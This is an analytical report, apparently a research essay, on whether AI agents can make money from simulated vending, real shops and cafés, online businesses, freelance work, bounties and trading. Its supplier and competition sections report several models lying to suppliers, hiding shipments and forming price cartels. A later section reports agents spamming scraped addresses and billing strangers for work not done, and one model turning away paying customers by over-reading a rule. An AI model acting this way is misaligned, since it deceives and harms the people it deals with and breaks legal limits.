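The past scores aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Halfway between the two models' dates, a straight line joining their scores passes through about $10,500 and the exponential through about $9,200. That $1,300 difference is about the size of the margins of error on individual models, which range from roughly $400 to $2,100 among the top ten. Andon Labs' line fits the record scores closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but over such a short period an exponential might fit nearly as well.

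Gemini 4 Carbon's score slightly favours the slower forecast. It beat GPT-6 Astra by $969 after two months, while the linear trend predicted a gain of about $1,640 and the exponential trend about $3,600. Redrawing the exponential from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon moves its date to early 2028. But Astra's margin of error is $1,074, so the slowdown could be due to chance.

Both curves must also flatten eventually, since one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks. Even if an agent took in $63,000 a year from a real machine, it would need about 16,000 machines to take in $1 billion a year.

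### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time skilled people need to do the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

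A 50% chance of success is far too low for most businesses, but there is a rough way to translate it into daily reliability. If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a time horizon of h hours, its chance of getting through t hours of work without a failure is

(1/2)^(t / h)

A 27-hour horizon implies about an 81% chance of success over an eight-hour day. Reaching 99% would require a horizon of about 550 hours, which is 16 months away at the current pace, and reaching 99.9% would require about 5,500 hours, which is 28 months away.

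These dates are only illustrative. An agent that fails a METR task often fails because the task was too hard, whereas a shopkeeper's work is mostly routine, and a failed task seldom ruins a business. Both differences make 81% too low an estimate of the chance that a business survives the day. But running a company is also messier than METR's tasks, which may lower that chance.

The trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would change the date of any milestone by only about four months.

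Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was probably less impressive than it looked on METR's chart.

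A more serious worry is that the tasks don't resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress at METR's pace, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. The internal data concern research, which is harder to judge than restocking a machine, so the gap may be smaller for a simple business.

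METR also found models weakest at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Much of a business is easy to check, such as whether a delivery arrived or a payment went through, but it may take months to find out that a choice of what to sell was bad.

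### Easy tasks, every time

An agent that can do a day's difficult programming may still get something simple wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Given several chances, these five models could solve every group, so they had the ability but were not fully reliable. Smaller, faster models were much less consistent, and one scored only 19%. An operator who picks a cheaper model to save on compute may therefore get more errors.

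This test probably overstates how often an agent running a shop would make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception. An agent that works mostly through email and a bank balance avoids many of those errors. Each question is also one-off, so the model can't notice and correct a mistake later. But no question depends on something the agent did three months earlier, and long runs tend to go wrong in tasks that do.

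### What a simulated market cannot show

The largest omission from Vending-Bench 2 is real demand. A formula sets how many customers buy, based on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. The agent has to choose popular products and price them sensibly, but never has to make anyone aware of the machine. Andon Labs reports that no business made more than four sales in MMM-Bench, where agents had to find real customers.

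The suppliers are also simulated, and several models took advantage of that. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competitor that it was already paying the discounted prices it had asked for, and the competitor matched them. Andon Labs also caught Grok 4.7 writing a policy in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not been charged for.

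Some of this would work on real people, since buyers have long bluffed about competing offers. But a supplier can ask to see an invoice, check with others in the trade or stop delivering. An agent that hides shipments for months may appear profitable while taking a risk that could end the business.

Collusion carries a bigger risk, because price-fixing is illegal in most countries. In a version of the benchmark with competing machines, Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. These deals can't have raised the single-player scores in the table, because those runs had no rivals to collude with.

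High scores don't require dishonesty. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made over $6,000 more than Opus 5.5, which lied. Nobody has measured how much GPT-6 Sol gained from its lies. A ban on lying would probably lower some scores without changing the general trend.

### Whether the bottleneck is easing

Reliability is improving quickly and looks like one of the bottlenecks that better models are most likely to remove. Most failures in a long run, such as forgotten orders and overpriced stock, come from the model or its tools rather than the market. Agents can already keep a simple simulated business running for a year, so by late 2026 unreliability alone no longer explains why real agents earn so little.

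Reliability could become the main bottleneck again with larger sums or longer periods, because nobody has tested for rare disasters. Even if all five runs of a model survive the simulated year, this rules out only an annual failure rate above about 45%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, Andon Labs would need about 300 runs without a failure, which would cost roughly $31,000 with GPT-6 Sol.

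## Finding customers who pay

In a simulation such as Vending-Bench 2, the program generates the customers. A real business has to reach people who have never heard of it and persuade some of them to pay. In 2025 and 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of an office shop, a boutique, a café and fifteen websites. Only the office shop eventually made a profit, and its customers already worked in the building.

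### Project Vend

Project Vend, the Claude-run shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, began in mid-2025. IntuitionLabs attributes the shop's early losses to a discount scheme and other errors. Andon Labs saw the same weakness across its vending agents that summer, and wrote that the agents "regularly prioritize pleasing customers over profitability".

These agents had no trouble finding buyers, so reach and conversion in the income formula were fine, but the margin was sometimes negative.

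Later models fixed most of this. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account, the first agent gave goods away and even hallucinated that it had a body. As the models improved, the machine began to make money, and by the end of 2025 the leading models could run one at a profit. (They could still be fooled: reporters at the Wall Street Journal bankrupted one machine by talking it into giving away its stock.)

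The agent went from losses to profit in about half a year, which is good evidence for the windfall reading, even if better scaffolding accounts for some of the change. But what improved was its pricing and judgment. It never had to find customers, because the staff walked past the machine every day. It also didn't need a lease or full-time clerks, whereas Andon Labs' next two businesses needed both.

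### Andon Market

Luna's shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. The founders signed a three-year lease, according to a Business Insider report that Slashdot quotes, although Komando says Luna signed it. Luna, which runs on Claude, described an ordinary business plan in an interview with Sherwood News: buy wholesale, sell retail, and use the margin to cover rent, operating costs and "hopefully profit". The stock included tea, chocolate, stationery, art prints, vinyl records and tungsten cubes. Luna was also considering renting out the back of the shop to another business.

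The remaining budget was $60,000 by mid-September, according to the SFGate report relayed by Slashdot. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model alone. The budget had fallen by $40,000 in five months, or about $8,000 a month. At that rate, the money would run out around the end of April 2027, two years before the lease ends. Part of the $40,000 presumably paid for opening stock and fittings, so the monthly loss may have fallen since. But if Andon Labs pays the rent or the wages separately, the true loss is larger.

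A lack of publicity is unlikely to explain this, since the shop has had far more press coverage than most boutiques get. It is also in a good location for passing trade. Yet SFGate's reporter found nobody else inside on a sunny weekday afternoon. When *IEEE Spectrum* visited, Felix, one of the clerks, had seen two customers in about an hour. Both took free pins and stickers, but neither bought anything.

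The stock may be part of the problem. SFGate's reporter compared it to joke Christmas presents, and a better model might choose things that people want. Buying from the shop is also awkward. To get a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, the reporter had to order from Luna by phone even though Felix was at the counter, and Luna misheard and said the shop didn't sell lollipops. A better model would mishear less often, but letting Felix use a till would be quicker.

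Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for its operator, Andon Labs. In September the company began letting outsiders apply to use Pion, the platform on which it runs its autonomous businesses. If the shop attracts users to Pion, Andon Labs could sensibly keep it open at a loss for years, so its survival would be weak evidence that it can cover its costs.

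It is also unclear how much Luna contributed to the results. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists decisions that no human approved first, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and describes asking Andon Labs' "Board" for help when a checkout tool broke. SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. Felix told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager. Luna probably does less than its post implies, because an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence and Felix sees the work every day.

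### The café in Stockholm

The Andon Café opened on April 18, 2026, under Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. In Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent acts as chief executive, and sub-agents handle purchasing, deliveries and messages from customers (Fortune, 2026). When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

The first reports on the café's finances differ more in tone than in substance. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had made over $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. It had therefore spent at least $16,000 within a few weeks, much of it on one-time setup costs. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is much more positive.

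Sales were brisk at first. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimates 50 to 80 customers a day. Sales of $5,700 in two weeks come to about $400 a day, or $5 to $8 per customer. That is plausible for a coffee and perhaps a bun. At that pace, the café would have taken in almost $150,000 a year.

Business then slowed, and by November, Tuutti found, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Ten sales would have to average $40 each to match daily revenue in the opening weeks. At $5 to $8 each, they bring in $50 to $80, which would not cover a barista's pay for the day.

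Mona's mistakes got a lot of attention. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf in view of the customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

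But a shortage of customers threatens a café more than a surplus of tomatoes does. Many early visitors came for the novelty of an AI-run café, which gave most of them little reason to return. Mona's odd purchases may also have made the food worse and kept people from coming back. Nobody has separated the two effects, though the size of the fall suggests that fading novelty was the larger one.

Andon Labs still expects both the shop and the café to become profitable. According to technews, the company said in September that rents and wages were high, but that each new model brought clear improvement.

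### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The businesses in MMM-Bench were online, so they had no rent or baristas to pay for. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had to come up with five business ideas, build the websites and find customers. Faisal explains that the $1,000 for each business came with a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, email and a way to take card payments. The agents could also start sub-agents, and had to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours. The businesses opened on November 30.

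Faisal's description of the human help is puzzling because he writes that Andon Labs allowed none, but also that Astra asked for it 21 times and that some models passed tasks to a person. Most likely, people were allowed to complete steps that blocked the models but not to give business advice. Some of these steps probably involved identity, since Astra would not accept websites' terms of service for a business and Fable would not enter a false birth date.

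Adding each model's revenue to the loss reported by Andon Labs gives the amount it spent:

| Model | Spent | Revenue | Sales | Loss | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $447 | $0 | 0 | $447 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,711 | $698 | 11 | $1,013 | 41 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $1,410 | $128 | 1 | $1,282 | 9 cents |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra won without selling anything, despite an average loss of $447. It spent an average of only $65 per business on advertising. It also took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Doing nothing would have avoided the loss, though Andon Labs said that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy" (quoted by Faisal).

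新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) also reports Andon Labs' remark that Astra's conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. In hindsight Astra was right about the 77 hours, because none of the fifteen businesses covered its costs. But early losses can provide useful information, and Astra's caution produced much less of it than Fable's sales, which showed that some builders will pay about $79 for a report they need for a building permit. An operator could act on that next month.

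Astra may also have been somewhat unlucky. Fable spent about $156 per sale, and at that rate Astra's $447 would have brought in about three sales. Getting none when three are expected happens about 5% of the time.

Neon spent almost as much as Fable, enough for nine sales at Fable's rate, but made only one, and luck is a poor explanation for the gap. Four of Fable's businesses sold something, so its lead doesn't come from a single lucky idea. Working alone is evidently a different skill from selling. Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others handed to a person, but it also promised customers things it did not yet have.

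### How close Fable came to breaking even

Every one of the twelve sales came through Google Ads, where the advertiser pays for each click. Ignoring other costs, an advertisement pays for itself if

conversion rate × average order > cost per click

Fable's conversion rate was 1.7%, according to Faisal, which implies roughly 650 clicks for its 11 sales. The average order was about $63, so each click brought in $1.08. If all $1,711 went on advertising, each click cost about $2.64. The true figure is somewhat lower, because Fable must have had other expenses.

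Faisal gives about 4% as the typical conversion rate for websites run by people. With the same clicks and prices, that rate would have produced about 26 sales and

$698 × (4 / 1.7) ≈ $1,642

Fable would then have lost about $69 instead of $1,013, assuming its costs stayed the same. It would have broken even at a conversion rate of about 4.2%. It could also have broken even at its actual rate if the average order had been $156 or its total costs had been 59% lower.

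This leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment each used about $400 of compute in 72 hours. If each of Fable's businesses used as much, the total cost would rise by $2,000 and the break-even conversion rate would rise to about 9%. That is more than twice the typical rate, so even an agent that sold as well as a person would lose money. However, most of that compute would go into setting up and managing a business, so it should not grow in proportion to sales, and a business with a hundred orders a day could afford it much more easily.

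Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.7% and 4%. With 11 sales from 650 clicks, the 95% confidence interval for the true conversion rate is about 0.8% to 3%. But the comparison is unfair to Fable, because the 4% presumably comes mostly from established shops with reviews and returning customers. A site that a person had opened the day before would probably also convert less than 4% of clicks, though nobody ran one for comparison.

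The total also hides large differences between Fable's businesses.

| Fable's business | Sales | Revenue | Spent | Sales needed to cover spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheck Desk (permit reports) | 4 | $316 | $450 | 6 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $338 | $841 | 5 |
| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow | 5 | $44 | $325 | 37 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | $0 | $95 | Unknown |

If extra orders cost nothing to fulfil and bring in the same average price, as the last column assumes, Rescheck Desk was two sales short of covering its costs and the funeral business was three short. Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow were much further from covering theirs, because their orders averaged less than $9. At $2.64 a click, about 30% of visitors must buy for $9 orders to cover the advertising.

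An operator looking at this table would probably keep the permit reports and drop the cheap products. After a few more rounds of this kind of selection, an agent like Fable might find something profitable, though perhaps very small.

### Three days, no cold outreach and Christmas

Seventy-seven hours is too short for customers to return, and repeat orders can make an unprofitable advertisement profitable. Rescheck Desk spent about $112 to win each customer and took in $79 from each. If half of them had later ordered a second report without clicking on another advertisement, the average customer would have brought in about $118, and the business would have made a small profit. Repeat orders depend on the product, since a builder may well need another permit but people who order funeral programmes seldom need more soon.

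But more time doesn't always help. The café lost most of its early trade over seven months, and Andon Market was nearly empty after five. An agent may also waste the time it has. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour experiment, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the run, and one, Muse, slept for over 40 hours straight.

The ban on cold outreach (unsolicited messages) took away a method that many new companies use to find their first customers. It is unlikely to have cost these agents much. Bottleneck Labs had no such rule, and its agents sent 2,797 spam emails without earning anything. With no sales from that many messages, the true rate is probably below one in 900. (The emails were not independent trials, so this is only a rough limit.)

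Those agents were also very bad at it. One based on Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from the forum Hacker News and sent them so much spam that someone started a public thread to complain. Another, based on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. A polite message to a local builder about energy-code reports might do far better, so the ban could hold back a more careful agent.

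The effect of the season is harder to assess. November 30 was Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days in the United States. More people were ready to buy, but more advertisers were competing for them, which usually makes clicks more expensive. Some of the agents targeted Christmas shoppers, as the name Santa Picked Up suggests. But 94% of Fable's revenue came from permit reports and funeral programmes, which have nothing to do with Christmas. The timing probably affected the size of the losses but was probably not their main cause.

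Scoring on profit alone may have distorted the results more than the season did. An agent has little reason to spend money on learning if its business will close in three days, and Astra's near-inaction is consistent with the goal of short-term profit. An agent told to build the most valuable business it could within a year might take more risks at the start.

### What a better model could improve

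Choosing a product depends largely on judgment, so it should improve as the models do. Fable's two best ideas served people who already knew what they needed, needed it soon and were likely to search for it online. Such buyers are easier to sell to than people who have to be persuaded to want something. All three models had the same tools and no reputation, so much of the difference between Fable's 11 sales and Neon's one must come from the models' choices.

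Pricing should improve too, as it did in Project Vend. An agent needs little skill to see that a $9 product can't support clicks that cost more than $2 each. Faisal's examples of poor service, such as turning away willing customers or promising goods that don't exist, also look fixable.

AI agents may already find it easier to build a product than to find customers for it. Bottleneck Labs put GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in charge of an iPhone app. The model impressed the lab with its engineering and made several legitimate improvements to the code. But it spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach people, and the number of users rose only from 61 to 66.

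Buying advertisements is the quickest solution to that problem, since a new website can appear in search results on its first day. Better models would write better advertisements and waste fewer clicks, but the agents using them may not keep the gains. Suppose an average order brings in $60 after the cost of the goods, and 2% of visitors buy. An advertiser can then pay up to $1.20 per click without losing money. If one agent gets 4% of visitors to buy, it can afford $2.40 while its rivals still stop at $1.20, and it keeps most of the difference. If all of them use the same new model, they can bid one another up towards $2.40, and much of the gain goes to Google.

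Some of the trust that makes people buy takes time to build, however capable the agent is. Somebody ordering funeral programmes for the next day needs them on time, and a website with two past customers has little record of delivering on time. Reviews, recommendations and regular customers all depend on earlier orders going well. A very good agent might earn them faster than most people, by answering within seconds and never missing a deadline, but after two weeks it still can't show two years of reliable work.

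An operator can instead buy a business that already has a reputation. The businesses that Skyfall AI acquired for its agent Steve-001 presumably came with customers, and their revenue figures, though mixed, are still better than anything in MMM-Bench. But buying a business requires upfront capital, and the price normally reflects the profits it already makes. The agent therefore earns a good return only if the business performs better under its management than the price reflects.

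## Paid tasks, bounties and trading

An agent needs no shop or audience to take a job that somebody has posted with a price, or to trade in a market where buyers and sellers are always present. Because the agent does not have to win its own customers, these routes test its skill more directly than MMM-Bench did.

### Freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and each comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median cost was $200 and the median completion time was 11.5 hours, while the averages were $633 and 29 hours.

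An agent gets the brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of the next best model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 of the projects. Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, whereas Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 is no longer the newest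 model, so the best rate today is probably higher.

Nobody paid the agents for this work, but the prices allow a rough estimate of what they would have earned. If the projects that Fable 5 completed were of average value, each attempt would bring in

15.8% × $633 ≈ $100

An agent that spent its full $150 budget on every project would lose $50 per attempt. It would break even at an automation rate of about 24%. At the current rate, it would make a profit if it spent less than $100 per attempt. Fable 5 may already spend less than that, since the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that most projects would not reach it.

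A real freelancer also has to keep clients, and one who disappoints five out of six will soon stop getting new ones. The agent could avoid this by submitting only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project the humans accepted, about two thirds of the projects it accepted would have disappointed the client.

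The benchmark also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that such tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. Newer models do better on less tidy work, though. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research organisation, such as graphic design and project planning. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. Work that earns two thirds of the marks may still be unusable, so this score does not mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks.

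There may be fewer of these jobs by the time agents can do them reliably. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Clients who once paid for a translation or a poster can now make one with a chatbot. Postings for entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the first quarter, but the average contract paid 13% less.

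Skill is currently the main limit on what agents can earn from freelance work, and that limit is easing quickly. But better models also make it easier for clients to do the work themselves, so an agent's income will probably grow more slowly than its automation rate. The remaining jobs are likely to be the larger ones, where clients care more about who is responsible for the result.

### Bounties with too many bidders

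Several hobbyists have tried to make agents pay for themselves with small jobs. In February 2026, one gave an agent a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026), a log in the agent's name, reports no revenue after twelve days. On one bounty site for agents, most tasks paid nothing, and the few that paid between $1 and $15 drew 50 to more than 180 proposals each. With a hundred equally good bidders, a $15 bounty is worth an average of 15 cents per bid, which may not cover the cost of writing one.

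Another agent, based on Claude Sonnet, took 41 days and over 200 runs to earn $6.74. Its operator, agenthustler (2026), reports in *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* that the agent first built products nobody could find. Twitter, Reddit and GitHub blocked automated sign-ups, and Hacker News hid its comments for a week. The agent then put 42 scrapers (programs that collect data from websites) on Apify, a marketplace where people were already looking for such tools. One scraper brought in nearly all the money.

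A marketplace with real demand does not guarantee sales, however. The Polish developer who applied for funding on Manifund had put twelve programs on Apify and had no users. He also looked at OpenTask, a marketplace where 290 agents offered their services, and found that nobody had ever hired one. Yet his agent had once won a bounty contest against 128 people.

These three accounts are weak evidence. The operators reported their own results, each ran a single agent with hardly any money, and a better agent might have found Apify in the first week. But all three accounts describe far more sellers than buyers. Better models would not fix that, and could make it worse by letting more people enter agents in these markets. Limited access also held the agents back, since an operator who had personally signed up for the blocked sites could have given the agent a much larger market.

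### Bounties for security flaws

Software companies also pay outsiders who find security flaws in their products, and they have real budgets for it. Many handle the reports through a platform called HackerOne. In June 2025 the start-up XBOW announced that its AI system had reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. The ranking is based on reputation points, so it doesn't show how much XBOW earned. XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before submitting them.

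A company can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, so it doesn't have to trust whoever found it. This suits an agent with no track record. But checking takes time, and too many worthless reports can lead buyers to stop paying for them. The makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 for this reason.

Skill matters more here than on the other bounty sites, and a better model should find more flaws. But each flaw earns a bounty only once, and companies can run the same model on their own code before anyone else does.

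### Alpha Arena

Trading avoids the shortage of buyers, because anyone with an account can trade at the market price. The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. On October 18, 2025, it gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days. The models could use leverage, betting up to 20 times the money they had. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), all six received the same instructions and market prices, but no news, and people could not intervene.

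ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives somewhat different final balances for the losing models, but both sources list the same models as profitable.

| Model | Return in Sina | Return in ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
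| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |
| Average | −28.0% | −29.5% |

The next contest, called season 1.5, began in late November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares, each under four sets of rules, making 32 accounts of $10,000 each. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that together they lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 34.6% under the rules that let it see its rivals' scores. Every trade costs money, and Grok made 158 trades, while Qwen, the winner of the first season, made 1,418 under the same rules.

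Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that models are good at research but bad at timing trades and deciding how much to bet. According to ThinkAdvisor, he also thinks that giving a model money and leaving it to trade does not work yet. Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026 and plans a second season with longer reasoning and web search, but that season had not begun by late November. The models in both contests are about a year old, so a rerun could well turn out differently.

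### Skill or luck

Qwen's 22% looks impressive, but a gain of that size over 17 days reveals very little. The size of the random swings in an account grows with the square root of time:

noise over n days = daily volatility × √n

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, measured how much prices moved on the exchange that Alpha Arena used. In a fairly typical group of trades, the hourly volatility was about 0.7%. That comes to 3.4% a day, or 6.9% for an agent that bets twice its money. Over 17 days the noise is

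6.9% × √17 ≈ 28%

An agent with no skill would then gain 22% or more about one time in five. If six such agents traded independently, at least one would do so about three times in four.

Now suppose that an agent really can earn 10% a month, the rate at which $10,000 becomes $1 billion in ten years. This is about 0.32% a day, so its expected gain over the contest is 5%, which the noise would hide completely. For the expected gain to be twice the noise, the contest would have to last

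(2 × 6.9 / 0.32)² ≈ 1,860 days

or about five years. A steadier strategy needs much less time. With a daily volatility of 1%, the same 10% a month would stand out after about 39 days. An agent that spreads its money over many small, unrelated bets can therefore prove itself far sooner than one that makes a few large ones.

Other contests also suggest that the rankings are mostly noise. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena's first season but was among the clear losers in six weeks of currency trading, according to HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* Qwen did well in both, but two good results are weak evidence of skill.

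There is better evidence that models lose money on average. The blog Flat Circle compared 11 trading contests, and ThinkAdvisor reports that the median model made a profit in only two. If the median model were as likely to gain as to lose, it would profit in two or fewer contests about 3% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the contests shared many models and some ran at the same time.

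### DX Terminal Pro

Alpha Arena's operator supplied its money, while members of the public funded DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day contest that began on February 26, 2026. DXRG (2026), the company behind DX Terminal Pro, announced the next day that over 1,500 people had deposited more than $6.1 million. This is one of the clearest cases of entrusted capital among the early episodes.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading contest in which each person had an agent that traded from a vault, an account on a blockchain. Owners could write a strategy and set sliders for risk and trading activity, but only the agent could choose trades. All agents used the same Qwen model. They traded 12 memecoins created for the contest, and the weakest coin was regularly eliminated.

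Owners eventually funded 3,505 vaults. Only 16.2% of them ended in profit, and the median vault kept 49% of its value. Yet owners withdrew 92% of all the cryptocurrency they had deposited. The 49% and 92% figures could both be true if the losses fell mainly on small vaults, or if owners withdrew a lot of money that their agents had never traded.

Every trade carried a 2.3% fee, which comes to roughly $460,000 on a total volume of about $20 million. That is less than 8% of the early deposits alone, so fees alone probably don't explain why the median vault lost half its value. The agents also tended to buy the same things at the same time. For example, 1,544 of them bought a coin called FEET within one hour on March 1. Of the 82 vaults that had bought it at launch and still held it when DXRG checked, 89% were losing money on it.

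Funding the agents may not have required much trust, because owners could withdraw unused money at any time and the agents could not withdraw anything. The contest was also openly a gamble, and DXRG's announcement called it possibly "the most insane DeFi experiment ever conceived". People who enjoy such a contest may not hand an agent their savings. Still, people put in $6.1 million in about a day even though the agents had no record of making money, which supports the windfall reading.

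DXRG's next system ran from June 2026 and let users create agents to trade cryptocurrency futures, mostly with play money. Barton and colleagues compared the agents with human retail traders on the same exchange. In one week in August, 15% of the agents made money, against 53% of the people. At some point in the first day, 43% of the agents' positions were up by at least 3%, but about half of those closed at a loss. The agents also used the same leverage in volatile markets as in calm ones.

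Some of this looks easy to fix, for example with a rule that lowers leverage when prices swing more. It is less clear that a better model would help. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading situations with several leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Price movements over a few hours may be too random for a cleverer trader to have much advantage.

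### Forecasting and profit

AI systems have become very good at forecasting, a related skill. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring round, they had led by 20 points.

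An agent could try to make money from this skill in prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and its price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. An agent that agrees with the price has nothing to gain from trading, however accurate it is, so it can expect to profit only when its estimate is better than the crowd's.

It also has to know how wrong. The Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, gives the share of its money that an agent should stake on such a contract:

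stake = (agent's probability − price) / (1 − price)

Suppose the true probability is 60% and the price is 55 cents. An agent that estimates 58% stakes 6.7% of its money on each bet, and its money grows by about 0.43% per bet on average. A fee of 2 cents per contract would take more than half of that growth. An agent that estimates 66% is also right that the contract is underpriced, but it stakes 24% of its money, which shrinks by about 0.27% per bet on average, even without fees. It loses money because its estimate is further from the true probability than the market's.

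Tests with real prices support this. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi between January and March 2026. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8%. On another market, Polymarket, where the models could look for contracts themselves, the average loss was 1.1%. One version of Grok won 71.4% of its settled bets there, but a trader with that win rate would still lose money if each contract cost 75 cents.

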